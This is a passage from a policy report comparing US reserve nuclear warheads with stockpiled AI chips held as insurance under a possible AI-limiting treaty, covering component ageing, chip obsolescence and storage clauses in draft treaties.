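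An equal limit would be harder for Russia to accept than for the United States. A ceiling of 3,500 warheads on each military stockpile would require Russia to give up about 900, while the United States would give up about 200, fewer than it already plans to retire by 2030. Russia would also have to open its warhead stores to some kind of inspection, which it has resisted since the 1990s. An equal ceiling would prevent either side from ending up with more warheads than the other, but whichever side could load warheads faster would still have a temporary lead.

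China may have asked the United States to cut its total nuclear arsenal. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that Trump told Fox News that when he asked Chinese officials to stop building, they asked whether he would reduce his own arsenal "by 2,000 weapons". This is only Trump's account, and Xi's published statement did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first.

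Stored warheads would be the easiest to trade. If a cut of 2,000 warheads could include retired ones, the United States could meet it with its 1,342 retired warheads and 658 from the reserve, without touching the deployed force. If the cut had to come from the military stockpile, it would take the entire reserve and 70 deployed warheads.

### The 2026 dispute over force size

The Pentagon's current review has not settled whether the United States should deploy more strategic warheads. In August, Elbridge Colby and Admiral Correll said the review would recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes but did not address that question, according to Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026). Congress has meanwhile ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to Minuteman III missiles.

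Weaver makes the most careful case for a larger force. When the United States and Russia negotiated New START, American planners assumed that a force big enough for Russia would also be big enough for China. He argues that this will stop being true once China is a nuclear equal, because the United States might have to deter both at once, or fight both if deterrence failed. It would then have to exceed the treaty's limits or change a targeting strategy that, in his view, has not failed in sixty years. He writes that the force must grow "significantly" beyond the limits, but also calls this growth "relatively modest".

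The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads, roughly 630 more than now. The reserve could supply the difference. Schneider quotes a Heritage Foundation proposal for 4,625 deployed weapons by 2050 and thinks the United States needs about that many already. That is 925 more than the whole military stockpile, including the reserve. Making pits for those 925 at the planned rate of 80 a year would take almost twelve years.

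Richter (2026), in *The Case for Re-MIRVing America's ICBMs*, wants several warheads on each Minuteman III because the replacement missile, Sentinel, is late and there are few other ways to expand the force soon. Balzer (2026), in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads*, also says the administration "would be right to upload warheads". Stricker (2026), in FDD's *Expiration of New START Offers Chance for U.S. To Revamp Nuclear Posture*, wants Washington to strengthen its forces before agreeing to new limits, but doesn't propose a number.

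Their opponents expect Russia and China to respond to any increase with increases of their own. The Quincy Institute adds that a race would be expensive and could push Russia and China closer together. It argues that imperfect limits are better than none, and cites a January poll in which 85 percent of Trump's voters wanted him to accept Putin's offer. *No, the US Doesn’t Need More Nuclear Weapons* (Giltner, 2026) warns that Trump's change of direction on nuclear weapons will expose the world to more serious risks.

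Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), proposes that the five NPT nuclear powers freeze their forces and promise not to add warheads to existing missiles and bombers. That promise would address upload directly, but checking it would require inspectors to look under nose cones again. The arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis has pointed out that China is unlikely to exceed New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, so ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility* suggests that China, Russia and the United States could all observe it voluntarily. Satellites could help check that limit, but it would leave each country free to load its reserve warheads.

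Some opponents of growth also cite the 2013 assessment, arguing that if the United States could have managed with a third fewer deployed warheads, it already has about 500 to spare for China. China's stockpile has grown by roughly 400 since 2020, so the margin looks adequate for now, but an increase to 1,000 warheads would exceed it. The comparison is crude because planners don't match warheads one for one, and the 2013 assessment assumed much better relations with Russia.

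Estimates of how fast China's nuclear arsenal is growing differ widely. Schneider infers about 200 new warheads a year from Trump's remark that China would be equal to the United States within five years. SIPRI estimates that China added about 20 in 2025. China would have to add about 95 a year from now until 2030 to meet the Pentagon's forecast. If SIPRI is right about the current pace, Washington can wait before uploading reserve warheads.

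The Atlantic Council's *Deterrence in a two-peer world requires prudence* falls between the two camps. It supports modernisation and hedging but calls for arms control talks now, because a build-up would give Washington no bargaining power in the near term. That is true of new missiles and warheads but less clearly true of stored warheads, since the Navy could load hundreds of them within about six months.

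### Why the record doesn't settle it

Government records could help test the two arguments, but governments rarely publish the relevant ones. Minutes showing that a president refused a cut because there was no reserve behind it would support the insurance argument. Russian plans for a force sized to match all the warheads the United States could load, not just those it deployed, would support the breakout argument.

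There are few cases to compare, because only the United States and Russia have negotiated large reductions, and both had reserves throughout. The best opportunity for a test came between 2001 and 2009, when Washington cut its stockpile by half. The stockpile's size was still secret, so Russia couldn't have known exactly how much the reserve had shrunk. That makes Russia's behavior an imperfect test of whether a smaller reserve makes a rival more willing to disarm. Washington later accepted lower limits in New START, which suggests that it didn't need a reserve as large as the one it had in 2001. But it still had thousands of stored warheads, so this is weak evidence of whether it would have accepted those limits without a reserve.

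SIPRI's estimate of deployed Russian warheads rose from 1,588 in 2022 to 1,796 in 2026 while the American figure stayed near 1,770, according to Fakti.bg's *Russia increases the number of nuclear warheads ready for launch*. The rise is hard to interpret because so much else changed in those years. Russia may have been responding to America's ability to deploy its reserve warheads, to the war in Ukraine or to no specific event, and some of the rise may come from better counting.

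An American upload would not clearly show the effect of reserves either, because Russia and China would be reacting to deployed warheads rather than stored ones. A better test, which neither camp in the 2026 dispute is proposing, would be for the United States to destroy several hundred reserve warheads, let Russia confirm it, and keep its deployed force the same. If Russia then became more willing to accept lower limits, critics of reserves would have their first direct evidence.

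## How stored warheads and stored AI chips lose their value

A stored warhead's reliability depends on how long it has been in storage and which parts technicians have replaced, but people who argue about reserves usually assume that it will work when crews put it back on a missile. Stored AI chips, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run large AI models, raise a similar problem. A government that joined a treaty limiting AI might store chips in case the treaty collapsed, and it would need to know what they would be worth years later.

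### Tritium and other short-lived parts

Tritium decays at a fixed rate however it is stored. Half is gone after 12.3 years, so 75 percent remains after five years and 57 percent after ten. The warhead's explosive power doesn't fall in proportion to its tritium. *Signatures of Aging* (Drell, Jeanloz et al., 1998) explains that the second stage won't ignite if the primary's explosion is too weak. A neglected warhead could therefore seem sound for years and then produce only a small part of its intended explosion.

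A country with a large stockpile has to keep making tritium. If the United States had exactly enough tritium for its 3,700 warheads and stopped production, after ten years it would have enough for about 2,100. This is only an illustration, because inactive warheads hold no tritium and the government doesn't publish the size of its spare supply.

Neutron generators, which start the fission reaction with a burst of neutrons, also contain tritium. Technicians can replace them only while a factory supplies new ones. *DOE IG Raises Questions About Sandia Neutron Generator Production* (Jacobson, 2014) reported that Sandia made about 600 generators in fiscal 2013 and would need to make 900 a year by 2016. Government auditors doubted that it could expand so quickly.

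Other parts age at very different rates. Young and Moulton (2014), in *Applicability of Industrial Test and Evaluation Practices to Nuclear Weapons*, describe how NASA sorts the parts of equipment that sits unused for long periods. Batteries have a short shelf life. Explosives degrade slowly and predictably. Unused electronic components can fail at random but otherwise last indefinitely.

Drell and colleagues were more worried about electronics, especially batteries, certain capacitors and solder joints, which they thought likely to corrode or change structure. They found no hard evidence that ageing explosives needed early attention, but thought the data too poor to predict when problems might appear. Moisture inside the second stage can also release hydrogen, which corrodes uranium. Their review is nearly thirty years old, and the United States has refurbished several warhead types since.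 In 2006 Sandia began a 30-year study of how electronics age inside a real warhead, according to Mobility Engineering's *Studies Look at Long-Term Aging of Electronics in Nuclear Weapons*. Earlier studies had sped up ageing artificially, and nobody was sure how reliable their results were.

Inspecting stored equipment can also damage it. Young and Moulton report that the US military once handled and tested its dormant electronic systems frequently. Up to half of some tests either caused a failure or led technicians to reject equipment that worked. Reliability improved greatly when the military tested less. An alternative is to test every part thoroughly at the factory, seal the system in an inert gas, and then leave it alone.

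### How long a pit lasts

Radioactive decay slowly damages the plutonium in a pit. When an atom decays, it emits a helium nucleus, and the uranium atom left behind recoils and knocks thousands of its neighbours out of place. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Plutonium at 150 Years* (2012) explains that the average atom moves once every ten years, although about 90 percent of displaced atoms return to their places within a fraction of a second. The helium collects in tiny bubbles, and scientists feared that after some decades the metal might suddenly swell and lose its shape.

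To simulate longer aging, Livermore's scientists mixed ordinary weapons plutonium with 7.5 percent plutonium-238, which decays much faster, so the mixture accumulated damage 16 times as quickly. They also kept it warmer to speed up the metal's self-repair. By 2012 their oldest samples had reached an equivalent age of 150 years without any sudden swelling. The results suggested that a pit would expand by only about 0.25 percent in a century. The metal became stronger but more brittle.

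These results are reassuring, but they came from pieces of metal two or three centimetres long, and the oldest naturally aged samples were only 50 years old. Hemley, Meiron and colleagues (2007), in *Pit Lifetime*, had already pointed out that strength tests of this kind stretch the metal slowly at room temperature, while explosives crush a real pit extremely fast.

Their report was a review for JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government. In 2006 JASON examined estimates of pit lifetimes that Los Alamos and Livermore had made from old underground tests of pits of various ages, laboratory experiments and computer simulations. A pit's "lifetime" is the time until the laboratories can no longer be confident that the primary will set off the second stage. The laboratories compare the margin, *M*, by which the primary's expected yield exceeds the yield needed to do this,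 with the uncertainty in their calculations, *U*. The lifetime ends when *M* falls to *U*.

If the margin shrinks by a constant amount *S* each year and the uncertainty stays the same, the lifetime is (*M* − *U*)/*S*, where *M* and *U* are the margin and uncertainty for a new pit. A design with a margin of 3, an uncertainty of 1 and a yearly loss of 0.02 would last 100 years. With a starting margin of 1.2, it would last only 10 years. The lifetime therefore depends on the design as well as the plutonium, and engineers can extend it by increasing the margin, for example by changing the mixture of boost gas.

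Hemley and colleagues concluded that most types of primary had credible minimum lifetimes of more than 100 years, and that the others had clear remedies. Livermore gives the two laboratories' minimum as 85 years, 25 to 40 years longer than earlier estimates. The figures are compatible if the 85-year minimum applies to the whole stockpile and the 100-year minimum applies only to most types.

In 2019 JASON wrote a much shorter letter, which the NNSA (2020) sent to Congress. JASON reported no impending problems but complained that the laboratories had given too little priority to studying plutonium ageing. It also warned that their computer models might not be valid for very old pits. JASON urged the government to start making pits again as fast as possible because, even under the best conditions, some pits would reach the age of 80 before anyone could replace them. It gave no new estimate of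 how long pits would last.

Scientists began to see some effects of ageing in plutonium after 2010, and in 2021 the laboratories began comparing new and old plutonium directly. The newest review, JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), found gradual changes that don't call present performance into question. JASON expects updated assessments for each weapon by fiscal 2030. The Arms Control Association reports that the NNSA has released only the executive summary. The summary gives no lifetime in years, so the 2006 figure is still JASON's latest public estimate.

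Both sides of the argument over new pit factories use these findings. The NNSA emphasises the uncertainty, which helps justify its production programme. Critics writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) argued that existing pits would last at least 60 more years and that the government should put the Savannah River plant on hold.

In 2020, the Department of Defense planned to replace the nuclear components of its main warhead types at about 45 to 75 years old. That is well short of 85 or 100 years, so ageing was probably not the only reason for the schedule. The present stockpile dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and most of its pits should last into the 2070s or beyond. Technicians can replace most of the parts that limit a stored warhead's life.

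### How a chip ages in storage

An AI chip contains no tritium, and an unused one has no heat or electrical load to wear it out. If it ages like the electronic components in NASA's classification, it could last for decades, but this is an inference from simpler parts. Nvidia's P100, an early AI chip, went on sale in 2016, so nobody has yet kept a modern AI chip in storage for twenty years.

A working data centre also needs circuit boards, power supplies, cooling systems and a network that joins thousands of chips. These contain capacitors, solder joints and seals. Drell and colleagues worried about these kinds of parts in warheads. A government could store the chips sealed in inert gas and keep spares for everything else, but it would still have to assemble and test the data centre before it could use the chips.

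Replacement parts could become hard to find. Drell and colleagues expected this to happen with the mechanical devices in warheads, because civilian industry was switching to electronic devices and losing experience with mechanical ones. Chips change much faster, so a manufacturer might stop making compatible boards and cables within a few years, and stop updating the software that lets new programs run on old chips. A government could keep copies of the old software, but it would need people who still knew how to use it.

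### How quickly new chips overtake old ones

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, estimates that AI chips' performance for a given price rises by about 49 percent a year. At that rate it doubles in about 1.7 years, with a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 1.4 to 2.3 years. Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did, after inflation, but has about 200 times the performance. In an older analysis, Epoch AI found slower progress, with a doubling time of 2.07 years for chips used in machine learning and 2.46 years for graphics processors in general.

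Company accounts suggest that chips stay useful for longer. A company spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, so assuming a longer life raises its reported profit. If it owns $60 billion of servers, it records a yearly cost of $10 billion if it expects to use them for six years and $20 billion if it expects to use them for three.

Most of the people who offer a figure have some interest in it:

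- **Cloud companies** gain from long lifetimes. An Economist article reproduced on DSHR's Blog (2025) says that Microsoft went from four years to six in 2022 and Alphabet did the same in 2023. Amazon and Oracle went from five to six in 2024, and Meta from five to five and a half in 2025.
- **Nvidia** defends four to six years, according to the National Law Review. Customers will pay more for chips that they expect to keep.
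- **Michael Burry**, an investor famous for predicting the American housing crash, argues for two to three years. He had bet against AI companies, so he stood to gain if other investors agreed.

Fortune (2025) quotes a still lower estimate of one to two years from a critic named Jarc, who points out that Nvidia now releases new chips every year. Jarc says the continued use of three-year-old chips isn't evidence of a longer life, because a few companies are selling computing power below cost. SiliconANGLE estimates about five years, because owners can move old training chips to less demanding work.

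The most telling example is Amazon, which in 2025 cut the assumed life of some of its servers back to five years, citing the pace of AI, according to The Dig. The change lowered Amazon's reported profit, so it had no obvious motive to exaggerate. Five years is still much longer than Burry's estimate.

These lifetimes describe chips earning money in a data centre. A stored chip earns nothing while newer ones overtake it. If new hardware takes *T* years to double in performance for the same price, a chip stored for *t* years has a relative value of 2^(−*t*/*T*). A value of 25 percent means a rival could buy the same performance new for a quarter of what the stored chip originally cost. Tritium decays by the same formula, where *T* is its half-life of 12.3 years.

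| Years in storage | Tritium remaining | Chip's relative value, *T* = 2.5 years | Chip's relative value, *T* = 1.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 57% | 44% |
| 5 | 75% | 25% | 13% |
| 10 | 57% | 6% | 2% |

The formula leaves out electricity. Rahman found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* that the energy efficiency of the best chips had doubled every two years. If that continued, a five-year-old chip would use nearly six times as much electricity as a new one for the same work, so old chips would be worth even less to a country short of power. But in a shortage of new chips, old ones could be worth far more than the formula gives, because it assumes that replacements can be bought.

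### Whether stored chips become worthless

A chip with a relative value of 2 percent can still do as many calculations per second as when it was new. It may even become more useful. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) notes that better software and algorithms often deliver large speedups on the same hardware. If we assume that better algorithms halve the computing needed for a task every two years, the same chips could do 32 times as much of that work after ten years. The gain would be smaller if the new algorithms needed more memory or other features that old chips lack.

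A rival with new chips could use the same algorithms, so the algorithms wouldn't help the owner of old chips catch up. They would help an owner that only needed to reach a fixed level, such as running an AI system good enough to defend its computer networks. So the claim that stored chips become worthless is reasonable for a race against new hardware but wrong for many other purposes. The claim also assumes that somebody keeps making better chips, which would depend on the treaty.

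A treaty that permits chip production would not slow the obsolescence of stored chips. It might, for example, restrict the largest AI systems while factories kept improving chips for other uses. With a *T* of 1.7 years, a store would lose about a third of its relative value each year, and the government would have to replace that share annually to maintain it. The share would be about a quarter if *T* were 2.5 years. Tritium, by comparison, decays by 5 to 6 percent a year. A government might do better to store few chips and buy new ones if the treaty collapsed, provided the factories were in its own territory or a reliable ally's.

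**A treaty that halts production but allows research** would stop obsolescence for as long as every country obeyed it. With no newer chips in use, a ten-year-old chip would be as good as any other. But owners could not replace chips that failed. If 2 percent of the store failed each year, about 82 percent would still work after ten years; at 5 percent a year, about 60 percent would. The United States has been in a similar position with plutonium pits since 1989.

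Algorithms would keep improving under such a treaty, so the surviving chips could do more each year. A store that was too small to train a dangerous AI system when the treaty began might be large enough a decade later. Because stored chips, unlike stored warheads, could become more powerful in this way, a limit on the number of chips might need to fall over time to keep the risk constant.

Engineers could also keep designing better chips without making them. If this work continued slowly during a ten-year halt, with a *T* of five years, the stored chips would still be the best available when the treaty ended. They would be most useful until factories could deliver new ones, which might take a long time if the factories had lost their staff and suppliers. The first new chips would be four times as good for their cost, so the relative value of the old ones would fall from 100 to 25 percent.

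**A treaty that also halts research** would come closest to preserving a chip's original value. Chips and algorithms would stop improving, so stored chips would neither fall behind newer ones nor become more capable. They would lose value mainly as parts failed and people who knew how to run large data centres left. But research would be harder to stop than production, because chip factories are large and few, while a small group can work on algorithms with ordinary computers. If some of that work continued in secret, the stored chips would gradually become more capable, and other governments might not know by how much.

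An old American warhead stays as destructive when Russia builds a newer one, although it can become useless if its missile goes out of service or a rival builds better defences. Its owner can slow its physical decay by replacing tritium, generators and batteries. Careful storage can also keep an AI chip working, but the chip loses value if someone else makes a better one. How well a store of chips keeps its value therefore depends more on whether the treaty stops the production of newer chips than on maintenance.

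## Keeping AI chips as insurance against a treaty's collapse

As of December 2026, no agreement limiting how many AI chips a country may own was publicly known. The closest equivalent is US export controls, which restrict what China can buy but not what the United States can own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of these controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime", but points out that they provide no way to check what a buyer does with the chips.

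Washington and Beijing launched a dialogue on AI risks in September. The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026) reports that American negotiators kept national-security export controls out of that month's trade talks. In Shenzhen in November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor even the military promise. Treaty limits on chips exist only in researchers' proposals.

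### What the drafts would do with surplus chips

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for the United States and China that other countries could join later. The treaty would ban large training runs, the computations that produce new AI models, but let people keep using existing models. It would cover any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

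The draft sets different rules for chips in different situations:

- **Chips in permitted use** stay with their owners in declared data centres, where inspectors check that nobody is using them for forbidden training.
- **Chips that inspectors can't verify** must stay switched off, and inspectors keep confirming that they are off.
- **Surplus and broken chips** count as working chips until inspectors certify their destruction. Owners may not destroy them unsupervised.
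- **New chips** come under inspection at the factory, and the council that runs the treaty may cap yearly production to prevent stockpiling.
- **The chips of a departing state** must leave its territory or become permanently unusable. The state has to give 12 months' notice and cooperate during that time.

The rule for surplus chips would count a retired chip until it is destroyed. This is stricter than the American practice with warheads, which removes a retired warhead from the official stockpile years before it is dismantled.

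The switched-off chips come closest to a warhead reserve, but a government could not lawfully use them as insurance because it would lose them on leaving the treaty. This rule probably would not work against the two countries that matter most. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that the council acts by unanimous consensus and that its first members would be the United States and China, so either could presumably block decisions about its own departure. The other members could still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. These threats might deter a small country, but they seem much less likely to make Washington or Beijing surrender its chips just after deciding that its supreme interests were in danger. Scher and colleagues concede the difficulty and cite North Korea, which left the NPT and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

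*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) summarises Plan A, a proposal from another research group, the AI Futures Project. Under the plan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause development of the most advanced AI in 2035, and resume it in 2040. Each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Destroying the chips would make little sense, since both countries would expect to need them again.

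Papers on verification are mostly about tracking chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) considers agreements that would verify all computing power above a threshold, which would presumably include chips in storage. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists methods such as documenting every transfer, inspecting factories and auditing inventories. It also warns that shared export controls would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break the agreement.

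### The case for storage

If two rivals agreed to destroy their AI chips and one secretly kept some, the honest state would have no chips with which to respond. If it had also closed its chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find a data centre with the computing power of about 10,000 H100s, but are less confident about smaller ones. By their figures, 16 H100s would take two years to reach the draft's limit for a single training run. At the same rate, 10,000 would reach it in little more than a day, and 100 times the limit in about four months.

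Tracking would have to be extremely good to remove this fear. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a short summary, gives the plan's figure for tracking as 98.5 percent of chips. At that rate, if the two countries owned ten million chips between them, inspectors could lose track of 150,000.

Governments may also refuse to sign a treaty if they can't undo what it requires. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Some Americans are just as suspicious of China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that AI rules, especially any that China proposes, would probably hurt the United States more, because China takes the benefits of agreements and prevents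 others from enforcing them. A government that distrusts the other side this much would probably not destroy its chips in return for a promise.

MIRI acknowledges a similar objection, that countries won't give up a lead if less cautious ones could then overtake them. It replies that a coalition controlling advanced chips, factories and cloud computing could deter and detect such an attempt. That is a reasonable answer about outsiders, but it doesn't help much if one of the coalition's two leading members cheats.

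Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, gives a more formal argument. In his model, an agreement holds only while each country has time to respond to a rival's secret progress by restarting its own AI development. A country that had destroyed its chips couldn't restart.

### The case for destruction

Scher and colleagues accept that destroying chips would lengthen the time a state needs to cheat successfully. The state would first have to build factories, which is slow and conspicuous. Although they expect superhuman AI to end in catastrophe, they still chose to keep the chips, because they think inspectors can verify how owners use them and because the world would otherwise lose the benefits of existing AI.

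Stored chips also make it easier to leave the treaty. A government with a stockpile could withdraw and increase its computing power without waiting for factories to make more chips, much as the United States gained options on the day New START expired. Its rivals would know this and plan for it, probably by keeping stockpiles of their own.

Gan's model shows how a growing stock of chips could undermine a pause even if everybody obeys it. He assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months while development stands still. At the start, a country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Two years later it would need less than six, because it would have far more computing power for the same work. With less warning, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter cheating. In the model, the cost of monitoring exceeds the value of cooperation after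 about 19 months, by which time computing power has grown almost ninefold. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start.

Gan's figures are assumptions, so the exact number of months means little. But the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests a milder remedy than destroying chips. Freezing their total number would remove most of the growth that shortens the warning time.

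Much of the disagreement over storing chips depends on how a government should respond to a cheater. It needs AI chips if it should race, but not if it should stop the cheater with sanctions, sabotage or force, as the MIRI draft allows. A government that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone would gain nothing by racing the cheater to build it.

An AI race would also be harder to reverse than uploading warheads. If Russia uploaded warheads, the United States could do the same, and both could later remove them. But nobody can reliably recall a dangerous AI model once copies have spread. Stored chips could therefore insure a country against falling behind, but not against the danger the treaty was meant to prevent.

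### Where the nuclear comparison holds

A stock of chips could outlast a treaty, as reserve warheads outlasted New START. Its value would depend on whether factories had produced better chips in the meantime, but its owner could exceed the old limit without making any more chips.

The parties would also differ in how much computing power they could bring back from storage. America's largest technology companies will account for about two-thirds of the world's spending on data centres in 2026, some $670 billion out of almost $1 trillion, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). The United States would therefore probably enter a treaty with more chips than China. If the treaty allowed each country to run one million chips, and the United States stored another five million while China stored one million, China could object to the American reserve as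 Russia objects to America's return potential in nuclear warheads.

Owners keep switched-off AI chips, like reserve warheads, because they can put them back into use. Storing the chips is therefore no more irreversible than storing warheads in a bunker, however carefully inspectors watch them.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Unlike stored warheads, idle AI chips could be earning money in civilian use. At 2025 prices, 100,000 H100s would cost about $3 billion. Owners would therefore press to keep their chips running, which the MIRI draft would allow.

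A running chip is more like a deployed warhead than a reserve one. It already has power, cooling and a network, so its owner might be able to switch it to forbidden training quickly. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow network cables, which would let people use existing models but make training impractical. Even so, a rival would probably have more warning if the chips were in a warehouse.

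Stored AI chips need a data centre before they can be used, much as a stored warhead needs a missile with room for it. An empty data centre with a working power supply is therefore like an empty place on a missile, and a treaty could limit both.

Large data centres are fairly easy to find because of their size and electricity use. Chips in a warehouse draw no power and give off no heat, so an undeclared store would be much harder to detect.

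The United States keeps reserve warheads partly because it can't make new ones in quantity. A country with access to working chip factories could make new chips instead of keeping a reserve, as Russia relies on its warhead plants. However, neither the United States nor China fully controls the factories it would need. Scher and colleagues report that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

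China is building its own supply of AI chips. The Korea Times cites a forecast that Chinese companies will take nearly 80 percent of the country's AI server market this year. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, says China is probably "many years behind", though he was defending American policy at the time. If a treaty closed the chip factories, each country would have a stronger reason to store chips.

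The United States keeps some reserve warheads as a technical hedge in case a whole warhead design fails, since its laboratories can no longer test designs with nuclear explosions. Engineers can test a stored AI chip by switching it on, so a modest number of spares should cover ordinary failures.

A security flaw or hidden off switch could still disable every chip of one model at once. This risk is serious because Nvidia designs most AI chips, but a government could reduce it by storing more than one make. A chip reserve would therefore be almost entirely a geopolitical hedge, and American nuclear planners never found a clear rule for how large such a hedge should be.

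### Terms for a storage clause

The table lists the provisions that the nuclear record suggests a treaty would need if governments insisted on keeping surplus chips. It separates those the MIRI draft already proposes from this report's own inferences.

| Term | Problem in the nuclear record | Already in the MIRI draft | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared totals | New START didn't count stored warheads | A register of chips, updated every 90 days | Declare empty data centres as well |
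| Equal return times | Russia expected the United States to upload more warheads | Nothing | Match how fast each side could reinstall chips |
| Joint custody | No treaty has monitored stored warheads | Inspectors at declared sites and approval for every transfer | Apply these rules to a reserve that the owner may reclaim |
| An expiry rule | The United States never set a date for giving up its reserve | Nothing for stored chips | Destroy the reserve on a schedule unless both sides agree to keep it |

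Declared totals should be the easiest to check. Inspectors could read a chip's serial number and run the chip to confirm that it was genuine. They can't do anything similar with a warhead because its design is secret.

Equal return times are harder to arrange because a treaty can't enforce a delay after it has collapsed. The delay would have to come from physical obstacles. Governments could store chips apart from their circuit boards and limit the number of empty data centres with a power supply. Suppose each country could reinstall 50,000 chips a week. A country with five million in storage would have no advantage over one with a million for the first 20 weeks, but then the smaller store would run out, so the treaty would still have to bring the totals closer together.

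Scher and colleagues mention several joint-custody measures that could make withdrawal harder. Each country could hold an off switch for the other's chips, or chips could stop working unless several governments kept renewing their licences. Countries could also put important data centres on foreign soil, where others could seize or destroy them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman criticises a version of this last idea in Plan A, which by his account would put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia. He argues that governments would be tempted to strike or seize such exposed sites first, perhaps because of a false alarm.

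Strong custody also conflicts with insurance, because a government has no insurance if a rival can stop it from reclaiming its chips. A storage clause would work better with seals and cameras that alert the rival when someone opens the warehouse. The owner could still take its chips back, but the delay in physically retrieving them would give the rival time to respond.

An expiry rule would address the American habit of finding new reasons to keep a reserve. The two governments could agree to destroy a fifth of the original store each year unless both voted to keep it. They would have the most insurance at the start, when they trusted the inspections least, and none after five years. But a government might leave in the fourth year because it still had some chips to take with it. Access to working factories would reduce the temptation to leave.

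The schedule would also depend on whether the treaty stopped research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI model to a given level falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, the governments would have to destroy two-thirds of the remaining store every year just to keep it from becoming more useful for forbidden training.
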